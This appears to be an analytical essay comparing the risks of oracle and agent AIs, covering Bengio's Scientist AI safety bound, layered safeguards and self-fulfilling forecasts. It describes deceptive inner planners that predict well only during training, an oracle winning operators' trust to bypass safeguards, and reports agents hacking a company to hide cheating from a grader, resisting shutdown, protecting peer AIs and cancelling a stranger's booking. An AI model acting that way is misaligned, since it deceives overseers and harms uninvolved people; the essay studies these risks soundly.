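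The respondent said that opinions would depend on how likely people think AGI is to cause an existential catastrophe. They thought superintelligent agents with the wrong goals were clearly bad news, but were much less persuaded by accounts of how an oracle would develop a drive to maximise something over the long term. They found it quite plausible that an AGI could be far more intelligent than people and far less agent-like, perhaps even if developers trained it by reinforcement learning.

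### Shared and agent-only causes

Splitting the risk by cause makes the disagreement clearer. Shared causes would lead to catastrophe with either an oracle or an equally capable agent, while agent-only causes would do so only with the agent. Suppose an agent carries a 95% risk, with 90 percentage points from shared causes and 5 from agent-only causes. Choosing an oracle would reduce the risk to 90%. If the two numbers were reversed, the agent's risk would still be 95%, but the oracle's would be 5%.

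| Shared causes | Agent-only causes | Agent's risk | Oracle's risk | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 points | 5 points | 95% | 90% | about 5% |
| 5 points | 90 points | 95% | 5% | about 95% |

Two people can therefore agree about the risk from agents and still differ by 85 points about oracles. So the reply to the 99.6% comment was only partly right, because someone's opinion depends on where they think the danger comes from as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. The writer's doubts about long-term maximising in an oracle are doubts about how much of the danger oracles and agents share.

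Both kinds of cause can also be fatal in the same case, so the gap in risk between an agent and an oracle can understate how dangerous agency is. Suppose shared causes would be fatal 90% of the time, agent-only causes would be fatal 50% of the time, and the two are independent. People would survive the oracle 10% of the time but the agent only 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), because with the agent they must escape both kinds of cause. The gap is again 5 points, even though the agent-only causes alone would kill everyone half the time. If the agent-only causes were certain to be fatal, the gap would still be only 10 points.

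An oracle with risk p can be safer than an agent by at most 1 − p, because the agent's risk cannot exceed 1. If someone believes that oracles are 99.6% likely to end in disaster, the largest possible gain over any agent is 0.4 percentage points. This small gap follows from pessimism about oracles, without any further argument about how oracles and agents differ, and it is not evidence that the pessimism is right.

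Misuse is the clearest cause of risk that oracles and agents share. Karnofsky granted to Tallinn that his reporting program would be "enormously dangerous", since anybody who controlled it could use its advice for their own ends. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a program with a harmful goal. Tallinn, who also worried about such a connection, described a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. This is an early description of a scaffold, and the combined system is an agent. Whether its risk counts against the oracle depends on whether we are comparing the machines themselves or the policies of building them, since a policy of building oracles includes what people later do with them.

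Other causes are harder to classify. Deceiving the operators is a shared cause only if the oracle has goals. A badly specified request could ruin a plan made by either system, but people have to carry out the oracle's plan, and they may notice the mistake halfway and stop. If they do, that catastrophe belongs in the agent-only column, even though the original error was the same. The size of that column therefore depends a good deal on how often human involvement stops a disaster. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Karnofsky that he had tried to state precisely what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress.

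## The case for taking small reductions in risk

Even if an oracle shares most of an agent's risk, that is no reason to build the agent. The commenter who put the risk of every option at 99.6% or higher would still have chosen the option at 99.6%. Some people go further and say that researchers should work on imperfect safety measures instead of waiting for a nearly perfect one.

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), made this case about the Singularity Institute, the charity that Karnofsky had criticised the year before. They said the institute meant to finish a theory of Friendly AI and then use it to build the first AGI. Fox and Sotala expected other teams to get there first, because a team willing to use any method that works, however messy, can move faster than one that needs a theory for everything. They therefore wanted safety measures for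 the messy systems too, and suggested possibilities such as boxes.

### A 10% chance or a 16% chance

They wrote that if the theory had only a 10% chance of delivering complete safety, it would be better to pursue a method that would provide only 40% safety but had a 40% chance of success. Multiplying the figures gives a 10% chance of survival with the theory (0.1 × 1) and 16% with the imperfect method (0.4 × 0.4).

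This comparison assumes that everyone dies if the chosen method never arrives. Suppose instead that an AI built without either method would turn out well 20% of the time. The theory then gives a 28% chance of a good outcome (10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%), and so does the imperfect method (16% plus a fifth of the remaining 60%). If AI built without either method would turn out well more than 20% of the time, the theory gives the better chance.

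It also assumes that the 40% covers everything people will ever build. If the world builds two such systems and each has a separate 40% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is only 16%, and the imperfect method's total falls to 6.4%. But people can pursue both methods, which gives a 24.4% chance of survival if the two efforts succeed or fail independently and don't compete for staff. Fox and Sotala recommended developing both in parallel.

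### Whether 40% is really zero

Yudkowsky objected to the figures. He wrote in the comments that many people had shown him ideas they thought had a 40% chance of working, but that he knew had no chance. He thought designers who are content with 40% never examine a design closely enough to discover that disaster is almost certain. He said he was not holding out for perfection and only wanted a probability of failure below 1.

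His example was an AI that rewrites its own code a billion times, where each rewrite has a small, separate chance of corrupting the system's goals. For the goals to have a 40% chance of surviving all the rewrites, that chance must be below about one in a billion. At one in a million, the goals have practically no chance of surviving. So a designer who hasn't thought about the rewrites might estimate 40% when the true figure is close to zero.

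One commenter answered that these failures wouldn't be independent. Either the AI's way of checking its rewrites has a serious flaw or it doesn't, so a long run of good rewrites is evidence that it doesn't. Another suggested that later versions might find and repair the flaw, but someone pointed out that the flaw could make the AI misidentify bugs. An oracle that runs a fixed program avoids this problem because it makes no rewrites. But Yudkowsky's more general warning still applies to it, since a rough guess from someone who hasn't worked through a design is weak evidence that the design is good.

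The same is true of rough guesses that a design is hopeless. Fox and Sotala wrote that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means "70%". A commenter added that if Yudkowsky put the odds of success close to zero, the realistic odds would depend mainly on the chance that his estimate was wrong.

Suppose somebody gives a 90% chance that Yudkowsky is right and the imperfect method never works, and a 10% chance that it is 40% safe. For this person, the method has a 4% chance of being safe if completed. Since the chance of completing it is 40%, the overall chance of survival is 1.6%, which is much better than nothing but well below the theory's 10%. To prefer the imperfect method, they would have to be more than 62.5% confident in the 40% safety figure. The reply about overconfidence is therefore a reason to keep the method as a fallback, but not to rank it above the theory.

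Yudkowsky seems to have allowed that a fallback could have some value. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said it was possible that some technique could produce a Friendly AI from a powerful system built of arbitrary parts, but added, "I'm not counting on it".

Yudkowsky's confidence is still disputed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in this, since their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Even if they are right about the book, weak evidence for near-certain disaster doesn't establish any particular lower probability.

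### Several fallible layers

If no safety measure is reliable, developers can use several at once. One commenter on the 2013 post proposed "many levels of security", including a box around an AI that its designers believed they had proved safe. Proofs can be wrong. A cryptography researcher in the same discussion recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

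Suppose two safety layers each fail half the time, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail. Both fail 25% of the time if their failures are independent, and 50% of the time if they always fail together, in which case the second layer adds no protection. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance that both layers fail is 37.5%.

Another participant thought a superhuman AI would get through every layer by one route its makers had never imagined, and called this perfectly correlated failure "a virtual certainty". The first commenter replied that this assumed the AI had magical powers. Adding a layer can't make escape easier unless it weakens the others.

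The objection is strongest when the layers depend on the same people. An oracle's operators may limit its answers, erase its memory and stand ready to shut it down, but an oracle that wins their trust could get past all of these safeguards. The objection is weaker when one layer works by removing the system's goals, unless training has given the system hidden goals.

Yudkowsky accepted a limited use for extra layers. A tripwire, which halts the system when it does something suspicious, might reveal an unsafe design early enough for the developers to abandon it. But he considered it suicidal to fix whatever set off the tripwire and carry on as if the system were now safe.

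Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the chance of several alignment techniques all failing depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures always coincided, all ten would fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

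They then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The cheap techniques, which include training on human ratings and training on another AI's ratings, share almost all their weaknesses. Both could fail, for example, if a system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In their analysis, Scientist AI avoids both problems because a system without goals has no aims to hide and the design doesn't rely on people grading its answers. They worry that a very capable system might develop agency anyway, or that a superintelligent chatbot without agency could still do great harm. They call the analysis exploratory and don't estimate how likely each condition is.

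An oracle restriction could therefore be worth more as an extra layer than its own failure rate suggests. Suppose the existing safeguards fail half the time. Adding a layer that fails 60% of the time, independently of the others, lowers the overall failure rate to 30%. Adding a layer that fails 40% of the time, but only when the existing safeguards also fail, lowers it less, to 40%. This assumes the layers can be combined. That is easy for a text-only box but uncertain for Scientist AI, which needs a new way of training.

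### False confidence

A restriction can make each system safer and still raise the total risk if people respond by building more systems. Suppose the restriction cuts each system's risk from 10% to 8%. If companies build two restricted systems instead of one unrestricted system, and the risks are independent, the total risk rises from 10% to 15.4%. Building about a quarter more systems would cancel the benefit.

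Building more systems can cancel a small reduction in risk more easily than a large one. If the restriction cut each system's risk only from 10% to 9.9%, about 1% more systems would wipe out the gain. If it cut the risk to 1%, companies would have to build more than ten times as many systems to wipe it out. So the objection is serious for people who think oracles are only slightly safer, but minor for those who think they are much safer.

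Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe one way this could happen. If AI seems safe, it attracts more money, which speeds up work on more dangerous systems. Investors respond to how safe the system appears, so the harm is greatest when a restriction looks much more effective than it is. Developers could reduce this harm by being honest about how little the restriction does, although they have a commercial reason not to be.

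Weak rules may have a similar effect on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. It finds that weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can lower overall safety, while stronger rules that apply to both can raise safety and performance together. One plausible reason is that the developer has less incentive to pay for safety if the specialists must add it later. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real companies behave this way, but it suggests that requiring hospitals to use AI only as an oracle could do harm if it leads the developer to take less care over the underlying system.

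### Postponing the failure

Cappelen and colleagues also have a more radical objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a spectator for chalk to improve her grip. The spectator should refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

They think safety measures for AI may work like the chalk. They assume that a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. They also assume that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be, and that safety measures make it likely to be more powerful by then. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then they shouldn't adopt the measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical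 instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time. They find their conclusion implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle about which assumption to give up.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no such precision. Others might try to limit the harm after a failure, but Cappelen and colleagues think this is harder still, just as cancelling the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing in the stone.

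A better reply is to look beyond the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first attack is the much bigger one on the town, yet saving the village is obviously still right. But the paper says that nobody can be so sure what comes later with AI, and that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions. It concedes that the balance is then "a complicated matter".

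An early accident is useful only if it changes what people do next. Suppose, with invented figures, that unrestricted AI would cause an early accident, with a 30% chance of persuading governments to stop development for good. Otherwise development continues, with a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 35%. A restriction that prevents the accident and lowers the later risk to 45% would make things worse. But if the accident had only a 5% chance of stopping development, the risk without the restriction would be 47.5%, and the restriction would be worth having. The risk is the same with or without the restriction when that chance is 10%. Even a modest chance that people would learn from an early accident can therefore outweigh a small reduction in later risk.

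Cappelen and colleagues allow that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because they help the climber up and also let her slow a fall. An AI limited to text is more like these handles than like chalk if its failures do less damage than the same failures in an agent. An agreement to stop at oracles, of the kind Byrnes proposed, would go further by limiting how far anyone takes AI development. But if people used oracles to design more powerful AI, the oracles would be like chalk, because they would help people climb higher without slowing a fall.

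The argument also has little force for the most pessimistic critics. If the first serious failure would kill everyone whenever it came, postponing it would do little harm and give people more time. The authors reply that a more powerful AI could do something worse than kill everyone, such as torture people indefinitely. They accept that if there is a limit to the damage, their argument applies only until a failure might reach that limit.

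### Free safety and costly safety

Critics of oracles usually accept that people should choose the safer option when it takes no extra effort, but they object to spending scarce effort on it. Suppose a team could use a year's work to turn an agent with a 99.9% risk into an oracle with a 99.6% risk, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. If it could instead spend the year on a search with a 1% chance of finding a design with a 50% risk, the expected reduction would be about 0.5 points. The team should do the search, but should still choose the oracle over the agent if both were already available. If the search had less than about a 0.6% chance of success, the year would be better spent on the oracle.

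Fox and Sotala thought that the people building messy systems might be better placed to make them safe, while the institute concentrated on the theory that almost nobody else was working on. A commenter agreed that the institute should spend little on boxes and similar measures, because universities and companies already did most of that research. But another commenter suggested articles on how to apply known computer-security techniques to AGI, since these would be far easier than the theory and nobody else was writing them.

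Even when the research is finished, a company that chooses an oracle to reduce risk can lose a good deal of performance. Dung and Mai expect systems trained the way Scientist AI requires to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, and they list this as the design's central weakness.

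## Whether training on prediction alone can produce goals

An oracle's safety advantage depends heavily on whether training gives it hidden goals. A system can end up with a goal that no programmer wrote, because training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on some measure, and developers choose the measure but not how the model reaches a good score. Bengio and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour that arises this way "implicit agency", and they warn that a system's answers may not reveal it. Implicit agency could come from imitating people who have goals, from rewards for pleasing users, or from an inner planner that happens to predict well.

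### Imitation, reward and inner planners

A language model learns by predicting human writing, much of it by people trying to get something. To predict the next line of an email from an employee who fears dismissal, a model has to work out what might help him keep his job. If someone later asks the model to write as an assistant that is about to be replaced, the same pattern could produce a plea or a lie. The model would output those words because a person might write them, not because of what they would achieve. But people choose such words for their effects, so a good copy can have the same effects.

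Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, suggest that imitation could explain some recent AI misbehaviour, especially misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task. Their example is "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. Imitation is a natural explanation, since human writing contains many examples of loyalty to colleagues, but other explanations are hard to rule out.

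Training on reward, unlike training on prediction, can favor answers that people like over accurate ones. Suppose a health official asks whether a plan will succeed, and the true chance is 40%. A common way to train a forecaster is to score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it answers q, its expected score is 0.4 × ln q + 0.6 × ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.4. If officials rate the answers instead, and they prefer to hear 70%, training will strengthen the answer 70%. A model that can predict what each official likes will do better still. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop his design, describes this in *The Case for Scientist AI* as training models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

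Developers also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. This strengthens whatever steps led to success, including steps nobody had in mind. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show how far agents can go for a score. According to Lu and Bengio, they attacked the company mainly to learn how to hide their cheating from a check that the grading program didn't actually make.

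An inner planner could arise even without imitated drives or rewards for effects. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objected that people who worry about this are imagining an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to make predictions, whereas in practice developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. Another participant answered that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. This claim is more specific than Yudkowsky's claim that thinking itself needs goals, and it depends on what training finds.

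Training a program on records of chess games could produce a planner, because the program will predict strong players' moves better if it searches for good moves itself. But this planner has no goal of its own. It searches for good moves for whichever side is about to play, first White and then Black, and the program uses the results only to predict the next move. The dangerous kind of planner would control the whole system and pursue a goal in the world. It would predict accurately during training because training would otherwise change it.

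Both kinds of planner could score equally well on the training data, so we couldn't tell them apart by their scores. The dangerous kind must do the same predictive work and also track when to stop being accurate, which should make it somewhat harder to reach through training. But a great many goals would give a planner a reason to predict well for the time being. We can't work out from these two considerations how likely training is to produce the dangerous kind.

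The kinds of training therefore carry different dangers:

| Training | Imitated goals | Goals from reward | Inner planner with its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Plausible | No reward for effects | Possible |
| Further training on human ratings | May remain from the text | Likely, mainly concerning approval | Possible |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | May remain from the text | Likely, concerning later outcomes | More likely, because planning earns reward |
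| Scientist AI | The data format is meant to prevent them | The design forbids such rewards | Possible, but very rare if the safety argument holds |

### How the Scientist AI Predictor works

The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Bengio and colleagues try to remove each source of goals in turn.

Before training, a program rewrites almost every text as a record that a particular source said it on a particular date. If a hospital director writes that a new drug halves deaths, the record states that the director made this claim on that day. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Even "Hello!" becomes a true statement once the record names the speaker. A plea not to be switched off would become evidence about the person who wrote it, and the Predictor would have to explain the plea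 instead of continuing it.

A system trained only on such records might still learn no more than what people tend to say. The design therefore adds latent statements about the world, whose truth nobody has observed directly. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. When a record contains a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to explain records well, because a single fact about the drug can account for trial results, doctors' reports and newspaper articles.

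Training then pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with some initial beliefs and updating them correctly on the evidence. The target is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 represents the initial beliefs, D_n is the n records in the data, x is what the question takes as given, and y is the statement being assessed.

Suppose the initial chance that the drug works is 50%. The director would praise it 80% of the time if it worked and 40% of the time if it didn't, because the hospital has invested in it. The chance of hearing praise is therefore 60%, which is what a system that imitates directors would learn. If the director praises the drug, the chance that it works is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 67%. Independent praise from a second director would raise this to 80%, but praise that only repeated the first director's would leave it at 67%.

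Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it doesn't depend on what the answer will cause. The target can still be wrong if the data are poor or the initial beliefs are bad.

The next requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no model is selected or rewarded for the effects of its answers on the world. The records stay fixed during a training run, and developers can't choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their effects after release. The Predictor learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing one outcome instead of another. If people later observe the effects of its answers, they can add those observations to the data for a future run.

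The last part is a guardrail, which operates only when people use the system. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 1.5% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.41. The guardrail would withhold that answer at a threshold of 0.3 and release it at 0.5.

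This guardrail relies on the Predictor to judge its own answers. If the Predictor consistently underestimated a certain harm, the guardrail would let through answers that caused it, so a separate argument has to show that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem concerns the probability that training produces one:

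probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, they sort Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the target. They then ask what share of the Predictors in each band would be dangerous if their settings were random, as they are before training. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

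After training, the dangerous share of any band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If training multiplies the dangerous share by at most 10,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 100,000. If training can multiply the share by 100 million, the limit rises to one in ten. At a billion, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

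These are upper limits, and the real probability could be much lower. If a dangerous Predictor is roughly the same thing as an oracle with hidden goals, even the limit of one in ten would support a large safety advantage for oracles. With the invented figures used earlier, a 10% chance of hidden goals gave the oracle a 3.4% risk, compared with 30% for the agent. Reducing that chance to one in 100,000 would lower the oracle's risk to about 1%, nearly all of it from causes that the theorem doesn't cover.

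### Premises that are argued, not proved

The theorem follows by simple algebra if C_bad exists, but the proof does not show that C_bad or R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, and they give informal reasons for expecting both to be low.

For R_shell, they argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

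Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw could produce all the errors. If one Predictor in a million had a fault that made it underestimate every risk of emotional dependence, the share of dangerous Predictors would be about one in a million, however many users there were. A hidden planner would also be a common cause. They reply that the whole pattern must still be rare among Predictors with the same loss, whatever produces it. That may be true, but the risk then depends on how frequent the common cause is, which can't be found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors.

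The rarity of dangerous Predictors before training is also weak protection by itself. A network with random settings almost never plays good chess, but training can produce one that does, because it rewards good moves. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on C_bad being low. The argument for a low C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards danger, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to go along with something that training does respond to.

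According to an appendix, the probability within a band is at most e to the power of (corrections − sparsity). Sparsity measures how unusual the dangerous patterns are among all possible patterns of error. The corrections allow for an unlucky starting distribution, for the number of different patterns that would cause harm, and for accidental clues that steer training towards them. With invented values of 40 for sparsity and 20 for the corrections, the limit is about two in a billion. With corrections of 38, it is about 14%. Bengio and colleagues expect sparsity to be far larger than the corrections, because it grows with the number of questions a Predictor can answer, while the corrections should depend only on the much smaller number of errors that the harm requires.

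They also say this could fail if the dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss, because such errors may then be common rather than sparse, even among accurate Predictors. To guard against this, the design must give questions about harm a meaningful weight in training. That will be hardest for unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior, so training has to work largely by removing inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers, and there are few observations that could contradict its answers about such catastrophes.

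Even a perfect Predictor is safe only if the guardrail works well over a long period, which Bengio and colleagues assume without proving. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, which is below the guardrail's threshold, and the increases add up. After 50 answers, the log-odds have risen by 5, so the odds are about 148 times higher. The chance of a harm that started at one in 10,000 would then be about 1.5%.

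The argument also assumes that the initial beliefs and the data are neutral, that the data are informative enough, and that the Predictor understands statements as people intend them. The program that rewrites texts exists only as a list of requirements. For readers who reject the claim about C_bad, the paper has a fallback result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest target and becomes as safe as that target. But this result doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors that come before that point, which include any Predictor people actually build.

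### Objections and limits

Gwern and Tallinn raised the possibility that an oracle would simplify the world or take over more hardware to answer better. Bengio and colleagues reply that changing the future cannot improve a Predictor's score on records that are already fixed. This is a good reply about what training rewards, but a harmful goal could still appear by accident, which is why they need the bound.

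It also depends on developers following the rule strictly. A company might train several Predictors correctly, then keep the one whose customers were happiest. It would then be selecting a model for its effects on people, even though the training code contained no reward. The paper forbids such choices, but commercial developers would find the rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the products that sell.

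The formal version of consequence-invariance has limits too. It requires that if two futures are equally likely under the initial beliefs, swapping them doesn't change how training treats a Predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and each published forecast affects its next step. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored positions. It could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse that number.

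Another objection is that a model may know something and not report it. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasons into sentences, and the Predictor has to assign each sentence a probability. If a plausible explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities should conflict and the loss should rise. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words, and that the Explainer solves only part of the problem. They argue that the bound still applies, since a hidden planner would have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do harm. That reply depends on the strength of the case for a small R_shell and C_bad.

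The theorem also doesn't cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate manipulation of the questions or the training data. It doesn't show that an agentic scaffold built around the Predictor would be safe, or that several Predictors would remain safe when they interact.

Misuse is a large omission. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that he now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of the AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. An oracle without goals could still help someone seize power, so the design could remove most of the danger from hidden goals but leave much of the total risk.

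Wiblin says critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as on paper, and fear that it will arrive too late. He was sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than present systems. If it were, he argued, companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. He has since published the safety argument, so the first explanation no longer applies.

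LawZero made a stronger claim in its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presented accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. On its website, LawZero adds that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper supports only the narrower claim that moving closer to the honest target shouldn't require a more dangerous Predictor. It doesn't show that developers can get close to that target as cheaply as they can train an ordinary model, and Dung and Mai expect that they can't.

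### What existing experiments show

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. None of the abstracts on LawZero's research page describes results from a working Predictor, and in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system's developers were still building it. The Canadian and German governments have now given LawZero C$300 million, partly for computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Before that grant, Bengio told Wiblin that a model on the scale of the leading companies' models would cost billions.

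The available evidence therefore comes from other systems. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which some leading models resisted being shut down while a task was unfinished. Such models usually learn first from human text and then by reinforcement learning, so their behaviour could come from either stage or both. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which they also cite, found that further training on a narrow task can make a language model misbehave much more broadly. Training can therefore spread tendencies well beyond its examples, but this doesn't show that a model trained only to predict would acquire lasting goals.

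Many of the incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because somebody had given the agents a goal. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person in the queue. When the user objected, it could not undo the cancellation. The agent pursued its user's goal by means he hadn't requested. This is goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't show that training had given the agent a goal of its own. Peer preservation is better evidence of such a goal, because protecting other AIs was not part of the task.

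Behaviour can also differ greatly between models from the same company with broadly similar abilities to act. In tests that Anthropic had mistakenly left connected to the internet, an older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably a real organisation, while a newer one stopped. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effects of training on prediction from those of reinforcement learning.

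One of LawZero's experiments is relevant to the inner planner that behaves well only during training. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal calculations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which switches off parts of a network and has been used by developers during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training even if nothing in the text indicates it. A deceptive planner would need some such ability, but the ability is not evidence that a model has a goal.

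### What result would settle the point

The most useful experiment would train several models with the same architecture, data and computing power. One would learn only to predict text, another would also receive reinforcement learning, and a third would be trained with the Scientist AI method. Researchers would then ask all of them factual questions where a false answer would serve some goal, such as keeping the model in use. They would need to know the correct answers and disguise the test, because a capable model might behave well if it recognised that it was being tested.

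A model without goals will still make mistakes, but whether it guesses too high or too low shouldn't depend on who benefits from the answer. Suppose researchers choose 1,000 questions about risk on which a model is equally likely to guess too high or too low. If the answers don't affect any goal it has, they should see roughly 470 to 530 underestimates. A count of 600 would be very unlikely by chance, though it could come from general optimism picked up from the training data. The researchers could check by changing only who benefits from a low estimate. If the model then mostly overestimated, that would be strong evidence that it was choosing its answers for their effects.

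If a model trained only on prediction showed this pattern repeatedly, and copying human characters didn't explain it, the claim that prediction alone is harmless would be false. How often this happened across training runs would still matter. If the models trained with reinforcement learning showed the pattern and equally capable pure predictors did not, that would support the view that oracles are much safer than agents.

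To test the bound, Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many in one such band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a search can miss them. A fair sample is also hard to take. Nearly all networks with random settings predict badly, so researchers would learn almost nothing from them about the accurate bands, where training is supposed to end.

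Researchers could skip R_shell and count how many finished training runs produce a dangerous Predictor. If 300 independent runs produced none, and the test for danger was reliable, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. That would show that prediction rarely produces dangerous goals at that level of ability. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs, far too many for large models, so a claim that strong will have to rest mostly on theory.

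## Harm an oracle could do through its answers

Even if training goes well and a very capable oracle has no goals and outputs only text, people will still read its answers and act on them. A forecast can bring about the event it describes, a fluent answer can convince people of something false, and an accurate answer can help someone who is planning an attack. A model that predicts documents can also predict one that a dangerous author would write. The probability of a catastrophe through answers alone, p, covers all of these dangers.

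### Forecasts that make themselves true

Let x be the probability an oracle announces for some event, and f(x) the event's actual probability once people have heard the announcement. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call x a fixed point if f(x) = x, meaning the forecast is accurate after people have reacted to it. A prediction is self-fulfilling in this strict sense if it is a fixed point and announcing it affects the outcome.

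In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run becomes

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The last term is zero when x is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these forecasts would be accurate if the newspaper published it. Only 10% and 90% are stable. If the newspaper announces 50%, the chance becomes 47.6%, and if it keeps correcting its forecast to match, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance becomes 71.8%, and the corrections raise the forecast to 90%.

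Scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it no reason to choose between forecasts of 10% and 90% if either would be accurate once announced. Under the quadratic score, a common measure of forecasts, an accurate forecast x of a yes-or-no event has an expected score of x² + (1 − x)², which is 0.82 in both cases. The two forecasts also tie under the logarithmic score. A perfectly honest oracle could therefore give either the forecast that calms the depositors or the one that ruins the bank.

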